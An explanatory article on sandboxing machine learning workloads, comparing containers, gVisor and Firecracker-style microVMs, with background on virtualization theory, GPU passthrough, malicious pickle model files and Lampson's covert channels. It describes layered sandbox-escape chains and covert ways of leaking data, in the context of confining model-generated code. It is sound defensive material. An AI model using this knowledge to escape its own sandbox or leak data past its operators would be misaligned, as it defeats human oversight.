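# Isolating machine learning workloads in virtual machines and sandboxes

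## What is protected, from whom, and how a virtual machine confines a program

Isolation means running a program where it can read, change and contact only what somebody has allowed. Any environment that does this is a sandbox. A virtual machine (VM) is a sandbox that simulates a computer. It has its own operating system and its own share of a physical machine's memory, and the programs inside cannot directly see anything else on that machine. Virtual machines date back to the mainframes of the 1960s, and according to the chip designer Arm (2019), they now underpin almost all cloud computing.

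Machine learning jobs need isolation more than most programs do, but it also causes them more problems. They run packages and model files from strangers, and often code that a model has just generated, on machines that also hold valuable data. They also depend on graphics processors (GPUs) for most of their arithmetic, and the people who worked out the theory of virtual machines left all devices for later work.

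### Assets and attackers

Five assets commonly need protection. Training data may hold patient records or customers' personal details. Weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them avoids that expense. Hidden test data is the set of examples that an evaluator holds back to measure a finished model. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) note in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security, that the test set must not overlap with the training set if it is to measure how the model handles new cases. User queries are the questions, documents and images that people send to a deployed model. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that a job uses to reach storage and other services.

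Credentials need protection because they give access to data and models. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's attack-simulation team, examines attacks on commercial services that companies use to prepare data and to train and deploy models. In each of its cases, on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI, one stolen key or token let the attacker copy out private datasets or finished models. The attacker did not have to find a flaw in the platform, because the credential was valid.

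Five kinds of attacker want these assets, and each starts with different access. Another tenant, meaning a customer or team whose workloads share the machine, is already allowed to run code on the hardware and only needs to break into a neighbour's share. The author of a malicious model file or package needs no account, because the victim runs the code. An outsider who has taken over a service through a bug or a stolen password has whatever access that service had. The machine's operator installs the software that everyone's workloads run on and can normally read all of the machine's memory. A contestant, meaning a developer whose system is being tested, would benefit from seeing the answers and may have written the program that the evaluator has to run on them.

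Ordinary virtual machines confine tenants and malicious files, but they do not by themselves protect a program from the operator. That protection requires a confidential VM, whose memory the processor encrypts.

### Kernels, containers and hypervisors

Every program on an ordinary computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. The processor enforces this control by running the kernel in a privileged mode and everything else in a restricted user mode. A program in user mode cannot operate a disk or a network card directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for example to open a file or send bytes. The kernel checks the program's rights before acting.

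A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with a separate file tree, process list and network address. All the containers on a host still make system calls to the same kernel. If a program exploits a bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls, it may gain the kernel's privileges, and the restricted view then no longer protects anyone on the machine.

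A virtual machine gives the program its own kernel. The physical machine and its software are the host, the operating system inside the virtual machine is the guest, and the hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps their memory and devices separate. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls the virtual machine but must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Arm distinguishes hypervisors that run directly on the hardware, such as Xen, from those that run within a host operating system, such as KVM on Linux. With KVM, the host's kernel is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

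Not every processor can support this arrangement. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out a condition under which a processor can. They described a virtual machine as an "efficient, isolated duplicate of the real machine" and set three requirements for the software that creates it, which they called a virtual machine monitor and most people now call a hypervisor. Programs must behave as they would on the bare hardware, apart from timing and the amount of memory available. Most instructions must run directly on the processor, which excludes software that interprets every instruction. The monitor must control resources, so that no program can reach anything the monitor has not allotted to it and the monitor can take back what it has allotted.

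Speed and control pull against each other here, since an instruction that runs directly on the processor runs unsupervised. The way out is the trap. When certain instructions come up in user mode, the processor stops, saves its place and jumps to a routine that the monitor has installed. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction privileged if it traps in user mode and runs normally in supervisor mode, their name for the privileged mode. They called an instruction sensitive if it tries to change the program's memory allotment or the processor's mode, or if its result depends on that mode or on where in real memory the program sits. Their theorem is then short. A monitor is possible if

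sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions.

The proof builds such a monitor, which runs the guest's entire operating system in user mode. Harmless instructions execute at full speed. Any instruction that could affect the allotment traps to the monitor, where one part determines what the guest may have and another imitates the instruction's effect on the simulated machine. The DEC PDP-10, a popular computer of the period, failed the test because of one instruction that was sensitive, since it switched the processor back to user mode, but did not trap. A guest kernel could therefore change mode without the monitor gaining control.

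Popek and Goldberg noted that the condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Their formal model has no input or output devices, and its definition of equivalence allows differences in timing. The theorem therefore does not cover devices such as GPUs or timing, which is one way information leaks between tenants. Both matter a good deal for machine learning. Current processors have also changed the mechanism. Arm processors add a privilege level reserved for the hypervisor, so a guest kernel keeps its usual privileges and the hypervisor chooses which operations trap.

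### What happens when a guest touches memory or a device

Take a program in a guest that reads one of its own variables. (The page numbers are invented.)

1. The program asks for an address on page 5 of its memory.
2. The processor looks up page 5 in a table that the guest's kernel maintains, and finds page 12 of what the guest treats as physical memory. Arm calls this an intermediate physical address.
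3. The processor looks up page 12 in a second table, which belongs to the hypervisor, and finds page 9,340 of the real memory.
4. The read goes ahead. Had the second table held no entry for page 12, or an entry that forbids reading, the processor would have stopped the instruction and handed control to the hypervisor.

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can write any number into the first table but can still reach only the pages that the second table maps. Another guest may also have a page 12, but it maps to different physical memory. If the two tables set different permissions, the hardware normally applies the stricter ones. Intel and AMD processors use the same two-stage scheme under other names, and *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists as one of KVM's requirements that a guest must not be able to access host memory that isn't assigned to it. Processors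 keep recent translations in a small cache, and Arm processors label each entry with its virtual machine's number so that one guest's entries are not used for another.

A program operates a device by reading and writing particular addresses, which the hardware connects to the device's registers. To simulate a device that does not exist, the hypervisor marks those addresses in the second table so that any access to them causes a fault. In Arm's example, a guest reads from a simulated serial port. The processor blocks the read at the second table, records the address, the size of the access and the register that should receive the result, and switches to the hypervisor. The hypervisor uses these details to work out which part of the port the guest was reading, supplies a value, and resumes the guest at the next instruction.

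Simulating a device takes a lot of work in place of one instruction, so guests tend to use simplified virtual devices, such as those of the Virtio standard, which are designed to take little work to simulate. Simulated devices also create a security risk. The code that simulates a device has to process whatever the guest sends, and an error in it may let the guest act on the host. Each additional device adds more such code. Partly to reduce this risk, a microVM, a virtual machine built to start fast, has very few simulated devices.

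Training sends a GPU a constant stream of commands and data, and stopping the guest for each one would waste expensive hardware. The usual solution is GPU passthrough, in which the hypervisor maps the physical card's registers into the address space of one virtual machine and the guest's driver operates the card directly.

But a GPU also reads and writes main memory on its own through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor's two tables. A guest could instruct its card to copy from any real address, including another tenant's. Even a non-malicious guest would get the wrong memory, because when its driver asked for page 12, the card would fetch the real page 12, which belongs to somebody else. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, on handing devices to virtual machines, calls DMA by far the most critical part of securing such a system.

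The IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device may read or write, closes this gap. The hypervisor gives the IOMMU the same address translation that applies to the virtual machine, so the card's request for page 12 goes to page 9,340, and a request for memory outside the virtual machine's allotment fails.

How finely an IOMMU can separate devices depends on the server's wiring. Two functions on one card may exchange data internally, and some bridges pass traffic between the devices behind them without sending it through the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into groups, each the smallest set that the hardware can isolate from the rest, and gives each group a single owner. In the Linux kernel documentation's example, a device behind a bridge shares its group with a second device, so the user has to take both. If several GPUs are in one group, an operator cannot safely divide them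 among tenants. Linux also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, which it labels "unsafe". Even a correct IOMMU controls access only to the host's memory, so data that an earlier tenant left in the GPU's own memory has to be handled separately.

### Lampson's confinement problem

This machinery stops a program from reaching memory or devices that it was not given. A year before the theorem on virtual machines, Lampson (1973) considered a harder problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which was whether a program can be stopped from passing on the data it is given. Suppose a customer gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else, and access control works perfectly, so the service sees only this data. The service may still do the job badly, but then the customer has the wrong answers as evidence. It may also leak the data to the service's owner, generally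 without leaving any sign.

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as the service writing a file that its owner collects later or sending a message to a process that its owner runs. In a less obvious one, the service encodes data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. On a system that forbids writing to a file while another program reads it, whether a file is busy conveys one bit, and Lampson showed that three such files make a working data link. A service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program can read the message from the slowdown. That link is noisy and may be very slow, but with a suitable code, any effect greater than zero is enough to send data.

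Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close them all, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even routine requests to the supervisor (in effect, the kernel) count as calls. Under the workable version, any program that a confined program calls must be either confined too or trusted, and the supervisor must be trusted because nothing can confine it. The customer must also be able to specify what the service puts into legitimate and covert channels, including how it uses the machine. Enforcing this might mean slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. A customer who will accept some leakage can settle for a limit on its rate.

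Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the same reason, a virtual machine still cannot guarantee secrecy.

The scheme applies to machine learning with little change. A hosted model is a service in Lampson's sense, and user queries are the customer's data. A contestant's program that runs over hidden test answers must report a score, so the score is a legitimate channel, like the bill. A virtual machine removes most storage channels, because guests need not share files. The bill can still leak data, and so can the slowdown as long as two guests share a processor.

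### A model file with hidden code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and the Python documentation's *pickle* page warns that a malicious file can execute arbitrary code during loading. An engineer who downloads such a file from a public hub and loads it may still get a model that works as advertised. Hawkins and Thompson describe an attack in which over 100 models on the hub Hugging Face contained a reverse shell, which is code that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker send it commands.

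Suppose the engineer's job needs a folder of training data and a token for the company's cloud storage, and nobody has restricted egress (traffic leaving the environment). The hidden code's access depends on where the loading happens.

| | Bare host | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read | Everything open to the engineer's account: the training data, the token, other projects, saved keys | The training data, the token, and any other folder the operator has attached | The training data, the token, and everything else inside the guest |
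| It can contact | The internet, the company's internal network, other programs on the host | The internet, and whatever internal machines the network rules allow | The internet, and whatever internal machines the virtual network reaches |
| To take over the host it needs | Administrator rights, which the engineer may already have, or a flaw in the kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a careless setting | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device, or a badly isolated GPU |

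The container and the virtual machine both protect the engineer's other projects and saved keys, provided that nobody has copied them inside. The virtual machine also puts a different and usually smaller body of code between the attacker and the host. Neither protects the training data or the token, because the job needs them and the hidden code runs as part of the job. If the network is open, that code can send out the data and the token even when the virtual machine works correctly.

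So an operator who distrusts a file gains more from first loading it in a virtual machine with no data, token or network connection, and copying out only the weights, than from running the whole job under stronger isolation. Making the loading step more secure, as *PickleBall* (2025) aims to do for pickle-based models, would help in all three columns.

### Attacks that isolation does not address

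Some attacks on machine learning never cross an isolation boundary. In a poisoning attack, an attacker who can alter the training data or add examples to it can steer what the model learns. An attacker who can only send inputs to the finished model may craft one that the model gets wrong. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of an email worded to pass a spam filter. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct a model by sending enough queries to its public interface and using the answers, without access to the weights file.

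Papernot and colleagues explain the first two with a little learning theory. Let D be the unknown distribution from which cases x and their correct labels y come. Training looks for a function h with a low expected loss,

r(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ l_h(x, y) ],

where l_h measures the error on a single case. Accuracy on test data estimates how well the search went, but only if training, testing and real use all draw on the same D. Poisoning changes D during training, and crafted inputs change it during use. The expected loss is also an average, so a model can score close to 100% and still fail on inputs that almost never occur naturally, and an attacker is free to pick exactly those.

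A hypervisor cannot stop someone from poisoning training data or copying a model through its public interface. The poisoned example arrives as data that the job requested, and a query that helps to copy a model looks like any other customer's query. Defences against these attacks have to come from the choice of data, the training method and limits on the public interface.

### How strong the boundary must be

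Practitioners hold three views on how much isolation is enough against the attacks it can stop. Some favor hardened containers, and consider a shared kernel safe enough if the operator limits the system calls that reach it or puts a user-space kernel such as gVisor in front of it. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of those calls itself. Others want a separate virtual machine for each workload because they think a shared kernel is too large and too exposed to hostile code to be the only barrier between tenants. Supporters of confidential VMs object that both arrangements let the operator read everything. They want the processor to encrypt the guest's memory and sign an attestation, a statement of which software the guest has loaded.

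## The case for containers and user-space kernels

Supporters of containers base their case on the threats a machine learning team is likely to face. Most of the code on a training cluster comes from colleagues, public packages or a model that is learning to program. When this code causes trouble, it usually fills the memory or deletes the wrong folder, and occasionally it tries to steal a key. Very little of it comes from someone who knows of an unpublished flaw in the Linux kernel and would use it on this cluster. On this view, a well-configured container stops the careless code, and a user-space kernel such as gVisor also stops most of the hostile code. The team can keep using its GPUs and familiar container tools.

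Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the Chinese technology company starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts programming tasks and learns from the test results. They preferred gVisor to microVMs because it fits the Docker and Kubernetes systems Tencent already runs, is easier to combine with GPUs, and works inside ordinary virtual machines instead of needing whole physical servers. *NitroBox*, a paper on faster sandboxes for the same kind of training, lists multi-tenant support among the features that reinforcement learning does not need.

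The premise is a judgement about likely attackers, and it fits a team that trains its own models better than it fits a cloud provider that sells computing time to strangers.

### How Linux restricts a container

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running AI agents, is a useful example because NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists each restriction with its default setting and gaps.

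Namespaces restrict what a container can see of the machine, and each covers one kind of resource. In OpenShell, a network namespace lets the agent connect only to a proxy that checks outgoing traffic, so a process that ignores the proxy settings still cannot reach anything else. A user namespace maps the container's administrator account to an unprivileged account on the host, so an attacker who escapes has few rights there. OpenShell leaves user namespaces off by default, and NVIDIA has not verified that they work with its GPU plugin for Kubernetes.

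Linux uses cgroups to limit a container's processor time and memory. These limits keep one job from using up the resources that other jobs on the same machine need, and Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends them for every sandboxed container.

Linux can also filter system calls with a feature called seccomp. OpenShell blocks 21 calls outright, including those that attach file systems, read another process's memory or load small programs into the kernel. It blocks a few others only when they have particular arguments. The several hundred remaining calls still go to the host's kernel.

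The kernel enforces separate rules for file access through a module called Landlock. System folders are read-only, working folders are writable, and the agent cannot open anything else. By default, if the host's kernel lacks Landlock, OpenShell starts the sandbox without these rules and logs a serious warning. Operators who want the sandbox not to start in that case have to choose a stricter setting.

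Finally, the agent runs as an unprivileged user. OpenShell applies the restrictions in a fixed order because some steps need rights or files that later steps take away. It sets up the network while it still has administrator rights, then switches to the unprivileged user, which requires reading the system's list of accounts. It then applies Landlock, which restricts access to that list, and lastly the main system-call filter.

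One careless setting can undo much of this protection. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* warns that sharing a host folder with the sandbox may cancel the file rules, and OpenShell disables such sharing until the operator enables it.

The filter also works best when it allows only the system calls that one program needs, because a filter that suits every program has to leave most of the kernel open. In their introduction for security researchers, gVisor's developers conclude that a program in an ordinary container is "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a competing design to promote, but their point follows from the kernel's role in enforcing the restrictions on the program that is attacking it.

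### How gVisor answers a system call

gVisor keeps the container format and puts a second kernel between the program and the host.

1. A program in the sandbox makes a system call, as it would on any Linux machine.
2. The host's kernel diverts the call to gVisor instead of acting on it. By default gVisor arranges this through seccomp, which needs no virtualization features in the processor. A second mode uses KVM.
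3. gVisor's kernel works out the answer from its own tables of processes, files and connections.
4. If it needs something from the host, it makes a system call of its own, from a short permitted list.
5. It hands the result to the program, which continues as if Linux had answered.

No call passes directly to the host's kernel, so the program cannot choose the exact arguments that kernel receives. How much reaches the host depends on the request.

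| The program's action | What gVisor's kernel does | What it asks of the host |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for its own process number | Looks it up in its own list of processes | Nothing |
| Waits for data from another program in the sandbox | Runs the connection between the two itself | Sometimes a call that puts a thread to sleep until the data arrives |
| Reads a file that the operator has shared | Finds the file in its own records | A read from that file |
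| Sends data over the network | Builds the packets with its own network code | A write of finished packets to a virtual network card |

When a program reads the kernel log, gVisor generates joke messages such as "Forking spaghetti code", so reading the log is a quick way to check which kernel the program is using.

The list of permitted calls is short, at roughly 68 according to Modal, a cloud platform that runs customers' code. In the usual configuration, gVisor's kernel cannot start new programs on the host or open network connections there. Originally, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, it could not open files either, so a separate helper process opened them and passed them over. Edera, which sells a rival product based on virtualization, points out that current versions default to a faster mode in which the helper hands over the shared folders and gVisor's kernel works on the files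 directly. That mode gives an attacker who has taken over gVisor's kernel somewhat more access to the host.

An attacker who compromises gVisor's kernel has still not escaped, because gVisor surrounds that kernel with the ordinary Linux restrictions, including namespaces and a strict system-call filter. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, an escape therefore usually takes a chain of flaws, and the project does not count a flaw in gVisor's kernel alone as an escape. The second flaw has to be in a part of the host that gVisor's kernel can still reach. A single bug is unlikely to compromise both gVisor's kernel and the host's, because they share no code and gVisor's is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. The design does not protect against side channels in the processor.

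The drawback of a second kernel is that somebody has to reimplement Linux. Programs fail if they need a feature that gVisor lacks, and gVisor's *Applications* states that there will always be missing features and bugs. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 programming tasks both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers. Under gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the problems they had found. One bug made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core in every agent's container, because gVisor overwrote a field that Linux leaves unchanged.

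A sandbox cannot fix a project's tests, so gVisor's small lead probably comes from unreliable tests and differences between runs. gVisor also had some gaps, such as on one set of 89 terminal tasks, where it passed 87 and ordinary containers passed all 89. The result still supports the claim that teams can keep their familiar tools for CPU-only code, but the tests did not cover GPUs.

### How the GPU proxy works

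A program that uses an NVIDIA GPU sends commands to NVIDIA's driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel. The commands go through ioctl, a catch-all system call whose meaning depends on the device. gVisor's developers normally don't let it pass such specialised calls to the host, but they make an exception for GPUs because gVisor does not reimplement NVIDIA's driver.

gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a proxy that copies the parameters of each command a program sends into gVisor's own memory, then sends the command to the host's driver. A memory address or file number from inside the sandbox means something else on the host, so the proxy has to find and replace it before sending the command. To do that, the proxy must know exactly how each command lays out its data.

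NVIDIA does not promise to keep that layout the same between driver releases. gVisor therefore carries a separate description of it for each driver version it supports and accepts only an exact match. Its developers follow the versions Google's Kubernetes service offers and drop the ones Google retires. An operator can force gVisor to treat an unsupported driver version as a supported one, but the developers will not accept bug reports from anyone who does.

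The proxy also limits what a program can request. It exposes only three kinds of device file and, unless the operator adds graphics or video, allows only computing and management functions. The list of commands it forwards came from running many GPU programs and recording which commands they used. The filter around gVisor blocks all other commands, even if an attacker has taken over gVisor's kernel.

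But a forwarded command runs in the host's driver with the privileges of the host's kernel. If the driver mishandles that command, gVisor's separate kernel does not help, because it only forwarded the command. The proxy also does not check the memory buffers that a program tells the GPU to use. gVisor's developers acknowledge this and urge users to install driver updates promptly, with or without gVisor. The exact-match rule can delay an urgent fix, because an operator may have to wait for a gVisor release before installing the driver that contains it.

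An ordinary container exposes more of the driver. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026), a promotional page, says that OpenShell can add a GPU without relaxing any security control. The settings stay the same, but the agent can now send commands to the host's GPU driver through ioctl, which is not on OpenShell's published list of blocked calls. The agent can therefore reach more of the kernel's code.

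"Full GPU access" also has limits under gVisor. For gVisor sandboxes, Google Cloud supports only some GPU models and only programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform. It does not support some GPU features, including RDMA, which large training jobs often use to let machines read each other's memory directly over a network. Google also tells customers not to let sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other.

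### Who relies on this design

Google developed gVisor for its own services and still runs millions of instances a day. It also sells gVisor isolation to customers through GKE Sandbox, an option in its managed Kubernetes service. GKE Sandbox now offers microVMs as well, but only the gVisor option supports GPUs and TPUs, Google's own machine learning chips. In Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for long-running sandboxes, an operator whose cluster already has gVisor can switch a workload to it by adding one field to the workload's description, as the project's *gVisor Isolation* shows.

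Anthropic runs the code that its model Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*. gVisor's list of users, to which companies can add themselves, includes OpenAI, which uses it for "some higher-risk tasks" such as running code, and Snowflake, which uses it to run customers' Python programs. Northflank, a hosting platform, uses gVisor for GPU jobs on machines that cannot run one virtual machine inside another. Anyscale has built gVisor sandboxes into Ray, its popular system for spreading Python work across many machines.

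OpenShell relies on ordinary container restrictions and adds no user-space kernel. It can also run each sandbox in a microVM if the operator requests it. Modal sells both gVisor and virtual machine sandboxes. The design works at scale, but several of its suppliers evidently have customers who want a stronger boundary.

### One flaw, many neighbours

Critics object that one flaw in a shared kernel exposes every container on the host, and that the same is true of a shared GPU driver. Google accepts the point for ordinary containers. Its guide to training with model-written code, *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, warns that a single escape could compromise a whole machine and recommends gVisor as part of the solution.

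NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) claims that techniques for escaping a container cannot bypass Landlock and seccomp. This is only partly right. Both attach to the process itself, so they can stay in force after an escape that exploits a misconfigured container, but not after an attacker takes over the kernel.

gVisor's supporters have a better reply, which is that an attacker needs two flaws where an ordinary container needs one. It works for the kernel but not for the GPU driver, where a single flaw in a forwarded command may be enough. For the driver they fall back on a more modest claim. A GPU job is mostly ordinary software with many third-party libraries, and gVisor still shields the host's kernel from all of that. The rest depends on fast updates. Modal promises to fix critical flaws within 24 hours and serious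 ones within a week, but it counts from the moment a fix becomes available, so customers remain exposed until the driver's maker has produced one.

Supporters also deny that virtual machines are inherently safer. gVisor's developers argue that the code for a virtual machine's simulated devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, though this argument is weaker against microVMs. Anthropic's engineers found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor all dependable, but a network proxy they had written themselves failed. This is good evidence that a mature sandbox is often not the weakest part of a system. It does not favour gVisor over virtual machines, since both worked reliably.

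The most practical reply is to control which jobs share a kernel. Because gVisor runs inside an ordinary virtual machine, an operator can give each tenant a virtual machine and use gVisor only to separate that tenant's own jobs. A flaw in the kernel or driver then exposes a tenant's work only to that tenant's own code. Where GPU jobs from different tenants share a kernel, a driver flaw still exposes all of them, and supporters of this design can suggest little more than installing updates promptly.

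## The case for a separate virtual machine per workload

Supporters of separate virtual machines argue that outside code should never run on the same kernel as anything valuable, such as another customer's job, a model's weights or the operator's own credentials. A kernel accepts several hundred kinds of system call, many with long lists of options. A hypervisor gives its guest little more than memory, processor time and a few simulated devices, so an attacker has far fewer places to look for a bug.

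The case for separate virtual machines comes largely from cloud providers, which run strangers' code. Lambda, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs short programs called functions for hundreds of thousands of customers. It originally gave each customer separate virtual machines and used containers to isolate that customer's functions from each other. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* why AWS stopped using the containers. Blocking a system call makes a container safer but breaks every program that needs the call. A trivial program needs only 15 different calls, but a typical Ubuntu Linux installation, by a count they cite, needs 224, plus 52 ioctl commands. A program in a virtual machine can use every feature of its guest kernel at no extra risk to the host, because the system is designed on the assumption that this kernel is hostile.

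### How Firecracker limits what a guest can attack

A virtual machine on Linux usually depends on two pieces of software. KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, runs the guest and controls its memory. A separate program on the host simulates the guest's devices. Engineers call this program the virtual machine monitor, although it does only part of the job that Popek and Goldberg used the term to describe.

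For years the usual virtual machine monitor was QEMU, which has more than 1.4 million lines of code and simulates over 40 devices. It can require up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu release that researchers examined. A virtual machine can therefore be a large target, and an attacker who takes over QEMU controls a program that may need almost any service the host's kernel provides.

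AWS kept KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines to the kernel, and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor of about 50,000 lines written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. AWS left out features that a typical cloud function doesn't need, including USB, video and sound, and Firecracker could not start Windows without significant changes.

The 2020 version of Firecracker simulated a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of code, the serial port about 250 and the disk about 1,400. The disk is deliberately crude: it offers numbered blocks of storage, and the guest's kernel arranges them into files on its own side of the boundary. If Firecracker had shared a folder with the guest instead, the host would have had to run complicated file system code on the guest's requests.

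To get from a Lambda function to the host, an attacker would have to work through several layers.

1. A bug in the guest's kernel gives the attacker full control of the virtual machine, but nothing outside it.
2. The attacker then needs a second bug, either in KVM or in Firecracker. A bug in KVM may be enough to take over the host, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.
3. A bug in Firecracker gives the attacker control of one process without administrator rights. Before the guest starts, a small program called the jailer locks this process into a restricted environment. The process sees only the files that its own virtual machine needs, and has a separate process list and network. It can make only 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 ioctl commands, of which KVM needs 22.
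4. To leave the jail, the attacker needs yet another flaw, in a part of the host's kernel that those calls can reach.

AWS built the jail from the same Linux features that restrict a container, but its filter has to suit only one program, which AWS wrote itself.

The evidence that this leaves few useful bugs is indirect. Agache and colleagues cite research that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and add that, in their experience, a monitor mostly uses that code. They also cite a comparison in which the host's kernel ran fewer of its functions for virtual machines than for ordinary programs, but fewer still for a library operating system, a design related to gVisor's. The case for virtual machines is therefore stronger against ordinary containers than against gVisor.

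Firecracker has also grown since 2020, and some of the new code had bugs. Firecracker 1.13 added an optional way to connect its simulated devices through PCI, the standard that computers use for plug-in cards. Firecracker 1.14 added persistent-memory devices and a device that gives a running guest more memory. Firecracker 1.16 fixed an error in the device that adds memory, which could leave a guest with access to memory that Firecracker had already counted as free. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-5747*, a flaw in the PCI code let a guest's administrator crash Firecracker and, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might have let them run code on the host. Operators who had not switched on PCI should have been safe from that flaw, which is a good argument for having few devices.

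### One virtual machine per function, user or job

A Lambda server runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs. Each has its own Firecracker process and holds one function of one customer. The same microVM answers successive requests for that function for at most 12 hours, and anything the function leaves in memory is still there for the next request. Agache and colleagues demonstrate this with a counter that goes up with each call to the function.

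Requests to the same function can share a virtual machine if the function's author trusts them all. A company that runs code written by its users, or by a language model on their behalf, needs to isolate each user or job. AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs for this purpose. A customer builds an image from a Dockerfile, the file normally used to define a container, and gives each user or job a separate microVM, which can pause and resume for up to eight hours.

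A virtual machine with its own kernel still connects to some shared software. On each Lambda server, one process sends requests to all the microVMs over a network connection and collects the responses. Agache and colleagues single out this exchange as important for security because it connects one customer's virtual machine to software that serves every customer. The hypervisor cannot identify malicious messages, so the process that receives them must be robust.

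### Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor

Many machine learning teams package their jobs as containers and let Kubernetes distribute them across a cluster. Kata Containers, an open-source project, lets teams keep this setup but runs the containers inside a virtual machine.

When a job's description specifies Kata as the software to start it, Kata starts a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and runs the job's containers inside. Kubernetes groups related containers into a pod, and in Google Cloud's version each pod gets its own microVM. The containers within a pod still share a kernel, but they belong to the same job. Google Cloud forbids containers with full administrator rights under gVisor but allows them in these microVMs, because the rights apply only to the guest.

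Kata needs a monitor to run the virtual machine. In 2020 it used QEMU, and Google Cloud now uses Kata with Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor that Intel started. Cloud Hypervisor is written in Rust and shares a lot of code with Firecracker, but it supports more hardware, including physical devices. It has also had errors in its simulated devices. Version 52 fixed a flaw in the simulated disk that made the monitor use memory it had already released, an error that is rare in Rust but still possible.

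Critics object to the amount of software this arrangement adds. In *Shielded but Lightweight*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that every container then has its own guest kernel, file system and start-up sequence. Their main concerns are delay and memory use, and they propose a rival design for Arm processors. The extra guest kernel does not weaken the confinement, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

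A microVM's stronger kernel boundary can also come with weaker defaults elsewhere. On Google Cloud, a gVisor pod cannot read cluster metadata, such as the project's ID, from the machine it runs on, but a microVM pod can unless the operator adds a network rule.

### Attaching a GPU

To give a virtual machine a GPU, the operator has to take the card away from the host and return it in a safe state afterwards.

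1. **Detach the card from the host's driver.** The operator first stops the monitoring programs that hold the card open, then unbinds it from NVIDIA's driver and binds it to VFIO, the part of Linux that hands devices to virtual machines. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* describes software that does some of this automatically. It turns off a setting that keeps an idle GPU initialised and restores it when the card comes back.
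2. **Take the rest of the group.** The other devices in the card's IOMMU group have to go with it. In an example from Cloud Hypervisor's guide, which phyllo.me hosts a copy of, the operator passes an NVIDIA graphics card to the guest together with its own audio controller.
3. **Place the card behind the IOMMU.** VFIO loads the guest's memory map into the IOMMU. Kubernetes treats this step as essential, and its GPU software will not start with passthrough enabled if the IOMMU is off.
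4. **Map the card into the guest.** The hypervisor gives the guest direct access to the card's registers. The monitor still handles the small configuration area through which an operating system discovers a device.
5. **Start the guest's driver.** The guest finds what looks like an ordinary GPU and loads NVIDIA's driver for it.
6. **Reset the card before the next tenant.** When the virtual machine stops, the host resets the card to end any remaining work and clear its settings. The operator also has to make sure that this wipes the card's own memory.

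Large jobs need several GPUs that can exchange data directly, which makes passing GPUs through to a virtual machine harder. In *outstanding issues with GPU passthrough*, a 2018 OpenStack mailing-list discussion, one cloud operator described guests whose simulated wiring was so simple that the drivers treated direct transfers as impossible. Kata can now copy the host's wiring layout into the guest, according to a report in Superuser, a magazine of the foundation behind Kata, on a talk by NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser.

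Some servers also have separate high-speed links between their GPUs. Data on these links does not pass through the IOMMU, so the operator has to divide the links among guests by other means. Kubernetes can restrict a guest to a set of GPUs that NVIDIA's Fabric Manager has separated from the others, but this feature is still at an early stage and is off by default.

### How passthrough moves the GPU driver

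The weakest point in gVisor's defence was the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the host's kernel. With passthrough, that part runs in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it still has to escape the virtual machine.

Driver updates also become less urgent for the operator, because a tenant with an outdated driver mainly endangers its own job. A guest can load any driver version, unlike a gVisor sandbox, because the hypervisor does not interpret the driver's commands. The best argument for virtual machines in machine learning is that they keep attackers away from the host's GPU driver while still letting workloads use the GPU.

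### Why Firecracker has no GPU passthrough

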